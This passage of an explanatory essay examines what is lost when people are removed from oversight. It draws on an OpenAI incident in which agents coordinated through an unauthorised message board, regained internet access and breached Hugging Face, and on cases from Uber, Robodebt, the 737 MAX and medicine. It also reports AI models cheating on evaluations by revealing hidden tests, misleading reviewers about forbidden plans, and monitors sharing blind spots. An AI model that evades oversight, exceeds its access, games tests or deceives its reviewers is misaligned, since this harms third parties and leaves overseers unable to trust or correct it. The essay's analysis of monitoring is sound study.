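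The agreement with OpenAI excluded the training, the strength of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's handling of the incident. The period it covered began on 26 June and so included the decision on 27 June to let the run continue. But the researchers saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, and the seven agreed questions were all about the agents, their instructions and the evaluation.

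OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. As in its pilot with four companies, METR assured readers that no unmarked redaction was important to its conclusions, and admitted that its need for companies' cooperation had influenced some of its drafting.

METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement didn't cover checking it. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist OpenAI's lawyers. Outsiders therefore depend largely on OpenAI to learn what its employees knew and decided. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report includes none of those employees' reasoning.

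### OpenAI's new rules for stopping

OpenAI is extending its AI monitors and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. When a monitor finds something worrying, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious warnings page people at any hour, and those people may end the experiment. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that a warning is a false alarm.

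Under this rule, people need a good reason to let a suspicious run continue, whereas in June the responders seem to have looked for a reason to stop it. The rule still depends on what they count as a false alarm. On 27 June, they might have counted an alert caused by a known evaluation as one. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which would make that classification harder to defend. It also plans to specify who decides whether to pause a system, isolate it, notify outsiders or restart it. Specifying who decides on restarts would have mattered on 7 July.

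Even if notification and a decision had each taken only half an hour, the agents would have taken about 320 more actions in that hour at their average pace on 11 July. OpenAI is developing tools to halt a whole type of evaluation across the company, and to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But OpenAI had used the investigation to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour, so success on the same case is only weak evidence of how the monitors would do on a different one. An earlier page also might not have stopped the agents, since the alert on 27 June reached people and they let the run continue.

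### Would an earlier stop have prevented it?

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone report this as an admission that the company could have reacted in time to prevent the intrusion. That goes slightly further than OpenAI did, because an earlier response might not have prevented it.

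OpenAI did stop on 5 July, but the agents that entered Hugging Face came from runs it launched after the restart. Halting the June run would therefore not have been enough by itself to prevent the intrusion. If the responders had halted it on 27 June, OpenAI might have repaired the one flaw it understood and restarted a week sooner, with much the same result.

A longer pause in July would have been much more likely to prevent the intrusion. The shared service was already down by 5 July, so keeping the evaluations off would only have delayed OpenAI's work. If the leaders had known about the message board, they would have had a strong reason to wait, since it showed that agents were cooperating across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. We can only infer that they would have acted on this. But if the evaluations had stayed off until 13 July, the intrusion would almost certainly not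 have happened, because the agents that carried it out would not have been running.

The pause might only have postponed a similar intrusion. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model regained administrator access to the shared service with material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue and only later as a result of how its models behaved. A pause that ended with another software repair would have left the main research model with the habits it had learned in training.

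Acting in late May could have prevented more, but that is also more speculative. By Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June, about two weeks after the internal team saw the messages and the internet access. This appears to be the model that did most of the damage, and it trained while agents could still use the message board and the internet. OpenAI later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one of its training runs. Closing the message board before 11 June would have given the model less opportunity to learn from it. The model might still have learned to communicate without authorisation elsewhere, because OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training in which it deliberately lets agents work together.

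The agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July and obtained the first data from inside Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, a little over three days later. That interval was the last chance to stop them. Even a slow response would have been quick enough, but OpenAI reports no sign that anyone there had noticed.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's AI analysts identified as the board's most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down, but it doesn't know which one. The remaining agents kept taking credentials that day, though the attack slowed well before Hugging Face locked them out.

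## What is lost when people are removed

OpenAI had nobody routinely watching the evaluation its agents escaped from, so there was no one to remove. More often, an organisation already has a person in place and is considering whether it still needs her. Suppose the hospital finds that the nurse who approves cancellations stops only 15% of the wrong ones. It might reasonably let the agent cancel scans on its own, but the nurse may also be doing useful things that the hospital never measured.

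### Six things a person may supply

| Contribution | What the nurse does | What can happen without her |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of faults | Notices that a cancellation is wrong | More patients miss scans |
| Local knowledge | Knows that one surgeon always orders two scans for a reason | The agent keeps cancelling that surgeon's second scan |
| Power to stop | Refuses a cancellation, or suspends the agent | Harm continues until someone else with that power hears of it |
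| Practised skill | Can run the calendar by hand | The clinics struggle when the agent is off |
| Someone to appeal to | Answers the phone and corrects the record | A patient who knows about the error can't get anyone to fix it |
| Willingness to dissent | Tells her manager that 30 seconds per case is too short | Managers go on believing that the checks work |

The hospital would probably notice some of these losses within days, when patients complained, but it might not discover the loss of skill until the agent failed a year later. A person can also supply one of these things without the others; for example, a clerk may know exactly what is wrong but have no power to stop it.

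Harm that follows a removal may have another cause. Suppose the hospital removes the nurse and, in the same month, doubles the number of appointments that the agent handles. If wrong cancellations also double, the extra work could explain the whole increase. To blame the removal, the hospital would need some idea of what would have happened if the nurse had stayed and the appointments had still doubled. The best-known cases rarely allow such a clean comparison.

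### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal crash investigators' report, says the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the human operator to take over.

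The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, and looked up about one second before the impact. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take control, and the other sat alongside with a laptop, watching the car's path and noting anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It said a new tablet had made the notes simple enough for the driver to enter, and that the change let it run more cars. The operator in the crash had begun her training as the note-taker and had switched to working alone less than five months earlier.

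Uber lost some ability to detect faults when it removed the second person, who might have seen the pedestrian. The NTSB adds that a second person reminds the driver of her responsibilities, and few people would stream a video for a whole trip beside a colleague. Even a colleague who looked at the laptop half the time, independently of what the driver was doing, would have reduced the share of the trip when nobody was watching the road from about a third to about a sixth.

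The investigators nevertheless named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. They concluded separately that removing the second operator had taken away a layer of protection and increased the demands on the other. The extra demands don't seem to have mattered that night. The operator said she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no alerts or entries just before the crash.

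Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference. Tests by Volvo and by a British research centre suggest that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber's supervisors rarely watched recordings from the camera facing the operator. The woman might have survived if any one of these protections had been working, so removing the second operator probably made her death more likely without being its only cause.

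When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put the second person back in the car. It also left Volvo's automatic braking on, reduced the top speed from 45 to 25 mph and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. These were sensible changes, but because Uber made them together, we can't tell from its later record how much difference the second person made.

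### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Uber kept one person in the car. The designers of Robodebt wanted to take officials out of most cases altogether.

Australia's welfare agency had long compared the income that people reported with tax records. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. The agency could claim a debt only after this review. From September 2016 an automated system sent 20,000 notifications a week, according to the overview by the Royal Commission into the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

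Neither of these two figures counts debts, though people often compare them as if both did. The later figure counts weekly letters asking people to explain a discrepancy, which an account by the Australian Senate calls "debt notifications", and the earlier one counts files that officers reviewed. The agency was still challenging people at about 52 times the old rate, with far less checking of each case.

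If a person didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system usually spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given. Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of a year and claims benefits in the second half, when she has no work. Averaging her income over the year makes her appear to have earned $1,000 in each of 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Australian law based her entitlement on what she actually earned each fortnight, so the system could claim back benefits she had been entitled to. By 27 January 2017 the agency had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

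The officers had caught errors and contributed local knowledge. One phone call to the woman's employer would have revealed that her job ended in June. People had also been able to appeal to the officers, and the agency deliberately took this away. Its staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online. The debt notices didn't explain how the debts were calculated. People had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, though the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

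People inside and outside the agency objected to the scheme. In January 2017, after the head of the agency told staff that nothing had changed in how it assessed income, a front-line worker wrote back that she was being "misled", The Canberra Times reports. According to a report described by SBS, intimidating senior leaders had created a culture in which employees felt they could not raise risks. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The agency corrected those cases but kept averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish such decisions. A Senate committee recommended a pause in June 2017, and the government declined. The government could have stopped the scheme at any time, but it kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019.

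An outside check made the situation worse. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that its rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers cited this conclusion against their critics. The Ombudsman had seen earlier legal advice that averaging might be unlawful, but accepted an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled a different department while the two departments were preparing the scheme. It cleared the other four people referred to it. Auditors of AI companies can be misled in the same way when they have to rely on the company to explain its own records.

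Averaging was unlawful whether or not officers handled the cases. In a manual version the agency ran in 2015, staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if nobody replied. Having a person involved therefore wasn't enough. The older procedure was useful because it required an officer to find out what someone had earned before claiming a debt.

Automation made a bad rule far more damaging. If one challenge in ten had led to a false debt under both systems, the old one would have produced 2,000 false debts a year and the new one 2,000 a week. Removing people therefore caused much of the harm, because checks were lost and the scale increased, but the unlawful rule was a separate cause. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.75 billion in claimed debts. It also didn't save the labour it had expected to, because the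 online system worked so badly that the agency had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations that would restore much of what people had lost. It called for a clear way to seek review of an automated decision, more face-to-face help, and better ways for front-line staff to report problems to managers. It also recommended that the government make its rules and algorithms available to independent experts and consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) repeats the commissioner's warning that the success of any reform would depend on the will of the government of the day.

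### The Boeing 737 MAX

An organisation can also keep the same number of people but take away their independence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has for decades let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. Manufacturers know their designs better than anyone, and the FAA would need many more specialists to do all of it itself.

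Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings from that sensor activated MCAS repeatedly before a Lion Air crash in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

A panel of aviation regulators from several countries concluded in 2019 that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. The U.S. House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing engineer had asked, three years before the first crash, whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the respondents who did certification work for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure. FAA employees can be under pressure too, but they don't depend on Boeing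 for promotion.

Delegation reduced independent detection of faults and made reviewers less willing to press objections. It is less clear that delegation caused the crashes. The FAA had certified earlier aircraft through similar arrangements, and Boeing had not told key FAA staff how much more powerful it had made MCAS during development. A government inspector given the same incomplete description could also have missed the danger. The direct cause was a design that relied on one sensor, and pilots had little chance to prepare because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. Delegation probably weakened a check that might have caught the fault, but no comparison shows how often a fully independent review would have caught it.

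### Doctors who worked with AI

A person may also keep her job but lose the skill that made her useful as a backup, which was one of Bainbridge's worries about automated plants. Some of the first direct measurements of this in medicine come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. An AI aid can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

In a 2025 paper, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI aid. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the counts as 226 of 795 and 145 of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5,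 so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The study was not randomized, however, and the doctors were using AI on some patients in the second period. If they tended to use it on patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. The season or another change at the clinics could also have contributed. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but there may have been differences they hadn't recorded.

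Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

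| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other patients, and that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. This is only partly reassuring, because doctors at a hospital that keeps its AI switched on would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

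The Norwegian result is also too imprecise to rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp runs from 24% lower than before to 12% higher. The lower end would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase about two years after they started, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some loss of skill. One of them did only 14 colonoscopies in that phase.

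The two studies are compatible. Deskilling is a plausible explanation for the Polish result, but neither study establishes how often it happens or how long it lasts. Both measured detection and didn't follow patients to see who developed cancer, so they can't show whether a loss of skill harmed anyone.

### Breast screening with one reader fewer

Some of the evidence for removing people comes from a trial in breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this arrangement or to one in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

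In 2025 Hernström and colleagues reported that the AI arrangement had cut the number of readings by 44% and found more cancers, 338 compared with 262 in groups of almost equal size. Some small cancers would never have caused any trouble, so finding more is not automatically better. The number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, is more informative. Gommers and colleagues reported in 2026 that there were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

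Women were assigned to the AI arrangement at random, so these results are much better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of Robodebt with what came before it. On average, removing the second reader from most mammograms did no detectable harm, and the programme found more cancers with less work.

The MASAI trial removed only part of the human role in mammography screening. The AI took over some of the detection, while a radiologist still read every mammogram and could call a woman back. The trial supports replacing one of two readers with this AI system in a programme with experienced radiologists, but it doesn't support screening without a radiologist.

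### What a non-inferiority trial tests

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new arrangement is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. This is the natural way to test the effect of removing people, because the usual aim is to save work without doing more harm.

An ordinary trial tests for a difference. If it finds none, the arrangements may be equally good, or the trial may have been too small to tell them apart. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers start by assuming that the new arrangement is worse by at least the margin, and the trial succeeds only if the data contradict that assumption. In practice, they calculate a confidence interval for the difference and check that its unfavourable end stays within the margin.

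In the MASAI trial, the rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This is good evidence against an increase of more than 18%, but a 10% increase is compatible with the data. If each group had had 88 interval cancers, the results would have looked identical, but the upper limit of the interval would have been about 1.34.

The margin is a judgment about how much extra harm is acceptable in return for the savings. Suppose the hospital compares its agent with and without the nurse and allows up to 50% more wrong cancellations. The hospital might need to observe only a few hundred errors in total to show non-inferiority, but patients could reasonably object to that margin.

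These trials can also miss rare failures. Suppose the AI has a fault that affects one mammogram in 100,000. In a group of about 53,000 women, there is a 59% chance that the fault never appears. If it does appear, it will probably add one case to a total of 80 or 90, which can't be distinguished from chance. A trial is even less likely to reveal a fault introduced by a later software update, which could cause the same error at every clinic at once. A second radiologist might have caught some of those cases, because her judgment doesn't depend on the software.

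Trials can also miss a slow loss of skill. MASAI enrolled women for less than two years, and its radiologists had learned to read mammograms without AI, so it can't show how well the next generation will read them. If the same doctors read for both groups in a trial and lose skill from using AI, their results in the group without AI could also get worse, which would make reading with AI look better by comparison.

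### Cars without drivers

Driverless taxis have gone further than breast screening in removing people, since there is nobody in the car to take over. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study of 56.7 million miles without a driver, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo estimated that the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing a suspected serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, than human drivers would have had in the same cities.

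Most of the researchers worked for the company, and the crash figures for human drivers needed adjustment because drivers don't report every minor crash to the police. An error in that adjustment would matter most for minor crashes and could hardly explain an 85% difference in serious ones, though that estimate is imprecise because there were so few serious crashes. The study covered too few miles for a useful comparison of deaths. Americans die on the roads at a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been expected to have less than one fatal crash over the distance studied.

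These figures are good evidence that a mature driverless car can be safer than an ordinary driver. They don't conflict with what happened in Tempe, where Uber was testing immature software and relied on a person to cover for its known weaknesses. They also don't show whether an attentive person in a Waymo would prevent some of the remaining crashes or cause new ones by taking over at the wrong moment. Finding out would require comparing the same cars on similar trips with and without a supervisor.

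A crash rate measures only some of what a driver contributes. A taxi driver can see a firefighter waving and move out of the way. During San Francisco's blackout, stalled Waymos delayed emergency crews. Those delays don't count as crashes, and Waymo's remote staff could do only part of what drivers would have done. Removing drivers seems to have reduced injuries while moving some of the drivers' other work to the emergency services.

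### Cutting adversarial testing

No one appears to have published data on how many serious failures an AI developer's systems had in use before and after it reduced its adversarial testing. People who expect such cuts to be dangerous may well be right, but they are arguing from how testing works and from other industries.

Evidence of what is lost when people are removed would be hard to collect. A company that cuts its testing usually releases a different model at about the same time, so a change in failures could be due to either. Fewer testers also report fewer faults, which can make a system look safer when it has only been examined less. A fault that a tester would have found in March might not hurt anyone until an attacker discovers it the following year.

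The closest evidence comes from Gray Swan's contest in late 2025. Successful attacks rose steadily during the contest, which suggests that half as many attempts would have produced about half as many successes. But the contest couldn't show how many of those attacks would have led to harm if nobody had reported them.

A developer with many similar products could learn more by randomly assigning each one two or six weeks of testing. A separate team could then attack all of them with the same effort, and the developer could track the failures customers reported over the next year. The study could include only products whose failures do little damage, so it wouldn't settle the question for the most dangerous systems.

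## Which parts of the work AI can take over

In the MASAI trial, AI scored every mammogram, but a radiologist decided whether to call a woman back. People and AI can split the work of checking AI systems in a similar way. Someone has to choose what to test, generate the tests, judge the results, investigate failures and decide what to do about them. AI can already do much of the work between choosing what to test and deciding what to do about failures, mostly where answers are easy to verify.

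### Choosing what to test

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest tests of how well public models can do AI research. One task was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

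Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now perform "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This and METR's finding can both be true if the bar is basic competence, since METR may still learn nothing it wants to know from a competently designed evaluation. An expert could also ask a model for ideas and keep the few useful ones, though METR's result suggests that she might have to discard a lot.

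It is hard to train a model to choose which evaluations to design. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a program can check, but nobody can check straight away whether an evaluation was worth designing. A test of how the hospital's agent handles a new date format would have looked pointless until the supplier changed the format.

### Generating the tests

AI does much better once a person has chosen the target. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes three auditing agents that Anthropic introduced in July 2025. One of them, the evaluation agent, builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher describes. A shorter post with the same title reports that 88% of the agent's evaluations measured what they were meant to measure. This is consistent with METR's result, because Anthropic's researchers had already decided which behaviour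 mattered. But at that rate, about six in every 50 evaluations would measure something else, and an auditor would have to identify them.

Another agent did adversarial testing by holding hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. It found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. With only ten behaviours, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident, though the agent also found some odd behaviour in a real model, Claude 4.

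Anthropic's newer tools include Petri, released as open source in 2025, which plays out adversarial scenarios with a model over several turns of conversation. Anthropic also built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with planted hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare auditing agents on the same problems. An agent's success on AuditBench depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and training a model not to reveal the behaviour made the audit harder still. An auditing agent's success rate therefore means little without a description of the behaviour it was looking for and how that behaviour was planted.

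*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla et al., 2025) compared manual and automated attempts on the same set of challenges. Automated attempts succeeded more often, though manual attempts were sometimes faster on challenges that called for creative reasoning. Participants chose their own methods, so those who automated their attacks may have been more skilled to begin with.

People have also broken defences that automated attacks rarely broke. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li et al., 2024), human testers attacked several defended models through extended conversations and succeeded on more than 70% of the harmful requests, while automated single-message attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. Some of this gap probably came from the extra turns rather than the people, and tools like Petri can now hold long conversations too. But a developer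 that had run only the automated attacks would have greatly overestimated its defences. People can also use automated tools in their own attacks, as the experts who broke Anthropic's classifiers did.

### Judging the results

AI can judge some results better than people can. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, the automatic classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers. Each command was short, and its danger was fairly clear to anyone who read it.

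Models do worse when a judgment has no clear answer. In its November tests, METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than humans. An auditor makes this kind of judgment when she decides whether 300 clean letters support a claim about next year's letters, or whether a model's odd remark was a sign of deception.

Even an automatic score may need a lot of interpretation. In June METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. On one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. A program that counted completed tasks would have counted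 these attempts as successes, so a person first had to decide what the score should measure.

METR later used the same model to read transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion. The model's cheating on a coding test is a good reason to check its reading, though it doesn't mean that the model will misreport a transcript.

### Investigating causes

The third of Anthropic's July 2025 agents tried to find hidden objectives in models, as the four human teams had done. It could chat with a model, analyse data and use tools for looking inside the model. A single investigator agent succeeded only 13% of the time. When another agent combined the findings of several investigators, the rate rose to 42%. Techzine's *Anthropic unveils audit agents to detect AI misalignment* describes that figure as the best result in certain cases.

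Repetition could explain a gain of this size. If each investigator has a 13% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.87⁴, or about 43%. But the agent that combines their findings must still pick the right explanation from several wrong ones, and extra investigators won't help much if they all follow the same false lead.

On AuditBench, tools for looking inside a model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only queried the model. The human teams, however, had succeeded only with deeper access. The agent may have been unable to use the information from inside the model, so its results are weak evidence that auditors can do without deeper access.

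AI agents are also taking on some of the routine work around an investigation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of the company's tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of its tasks in writing code for the systems that run its models. Their estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. These are OpenAI's own figures, and noticing a problem in a training run is easier than explaining its cause.

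### Repairing known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI devise repairs. They chose ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception and caving to a user's mistaken belief, that researchers could already measure with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. A separate program did the scoring so that the agents couldn't see the test questions. The researchers disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

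The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't known about and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they improved almost all the results in conversations run by Petri.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents also benefited from luck, because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each received a score with a typical random error of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high.

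Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that the researchers paid people. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, while one person working the full eight hours would cost $1,200. These figures exclude the computing power for training and the human work of building the benchmarks.

The agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own. But people had already picked the ten behaviours and the benchmarks, so this result doesn't show that agents can choose the direction of the research without people. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents would have nothing to improve against if a failure were too new or rare to have a benchmark.

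They also tried having a weaker model repair a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data that raised the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covers only the ten behaviours and comes from Petri, the tool Sonnet 5 used to choose between its attempts. So the result provides little evidence about faults that Petri doesn't look for.

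### Deciding what to do

There is much less evidence about whether AI can decide what to do with a finding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 calls the model "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers", and OpenAI reports that people remain central to its research. Both companies were describing research in general, and much of that work is easier to test than a decision to delay a product.

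AI can make some narrow decisions, such as blocking a command until a person has looked at it. This works best when a mistaken stop would do little harm and waiting for a person would do a lot. Deciding whether to release a system is different because it depends on how much risk to accept and who will bear it. With a more accurate model, the hospital could learn that its agent would wrongly cancel three scans a month, but it would still have to decide whether three was too many.

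### Why companies will use AI checkers anyway

People can't read everything that agents now do. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000, more than double the September figure. One month's growth may not continue, but at 62% a month, usage would double about every six weeks, and no company could hire and train reviewers at that rate.

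Besides handling more material, AI can work faster than people. Hugging Face's AI agents reconstructed an intrusion at the company in hours instead of days, and a monitor that reads an agent's actions as they happen can page someone while there is still time to intervene. Without an AI checker, often nobody would read the transcript at all. In those cases, even a checker that misses half the problems is an improvement, as long as nobody treats a lack of alerts as proof that there are no problems.

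### Shared blind spots

In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents sometimes cheated, and the model they ran on, Claude Opus 4.8, did most of the work of catching them. A copy of the model read each method's code before approving it. After each run, a monitor searched the agents' full records for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever the monitor flagged. This process confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%.

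In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In ten, agents had built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in eight they had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some cases involved more than one kind of cheating). No cheating method became one of the study's reported results, so the checks clearly helped. But 2.4% is only the share that the checks caught. If Opus 4.8 treats a trick as legitimate, it could use the trick as a researcher and then approve it as a reviewer, and the trick would not be counted.

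The agents also tended to propose similar methods. Of those for reducing the model's tendency to cave to users, 98% took the same basic approach, and for power-seeking the figure was 95%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant research literature, which human researchers read too. Agreement on a good method does no harm, but five agents agreeing is much less reassuring than five people reaching the same answer separately.

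Other studies have found that models share errors and favour work like their own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could often recognise text they had written, and that the better they were at this, the more they favoured their own text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

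Using a model from another company helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests. On a question with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. These studies used older models and mostly short questions, so they don't show how many faults two current models would both miss in an audit. They are still a good reason for a company to measure that overlap before counting a second AI checker as independent.

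In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models. Anthropic said it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. This kind of exchange brings in different people and tests as well as a different model, and the people and tests may matter more than the model.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), expect the problem to get worse as AI does more of the research into its own safety. They argue that this could go badly wrong even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, which removes only the errors that people notice. Models also make mistakes that a human researcher probably wouldn't, so a reviewer may not look for them. For instance, an agent might save a test for hidden scheming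 in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test would then know what the test was for.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine the evidence. Suppose 20 AI-written studies each conclude that a model is safe. If all 20 rely on the same mistaken assumption about what a safe model looks like, they may be worth little more than one study. Each could otherwise be sound, so a reviewer who read them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue this but don't measure it, and human researchers share assumptions too. But people often build careers on attacking assumptions they disagree with, and a company would have to arrange for its AI researchers to do the same.

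AI checkers and people can also rely on the same evidence. Much monitoring depends on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In September 2026, OpenAI said its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. If models stop writing down their plans in a form others can follow, a person and an AI monitor reading the same transcript will both miss those plans.

### Checking a sample

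One common proposal is to let AI check everything and have people check a sample of its work. Suppose an AI checker reads 10,000 transcripts and wrongly passes ten that describe serious misconduct. A person who reads 100 of the passed transcripts, chosen at random, has only about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten. Random samples can show whether a checker makes mistakes often, but they are a poor way to find rare ones.

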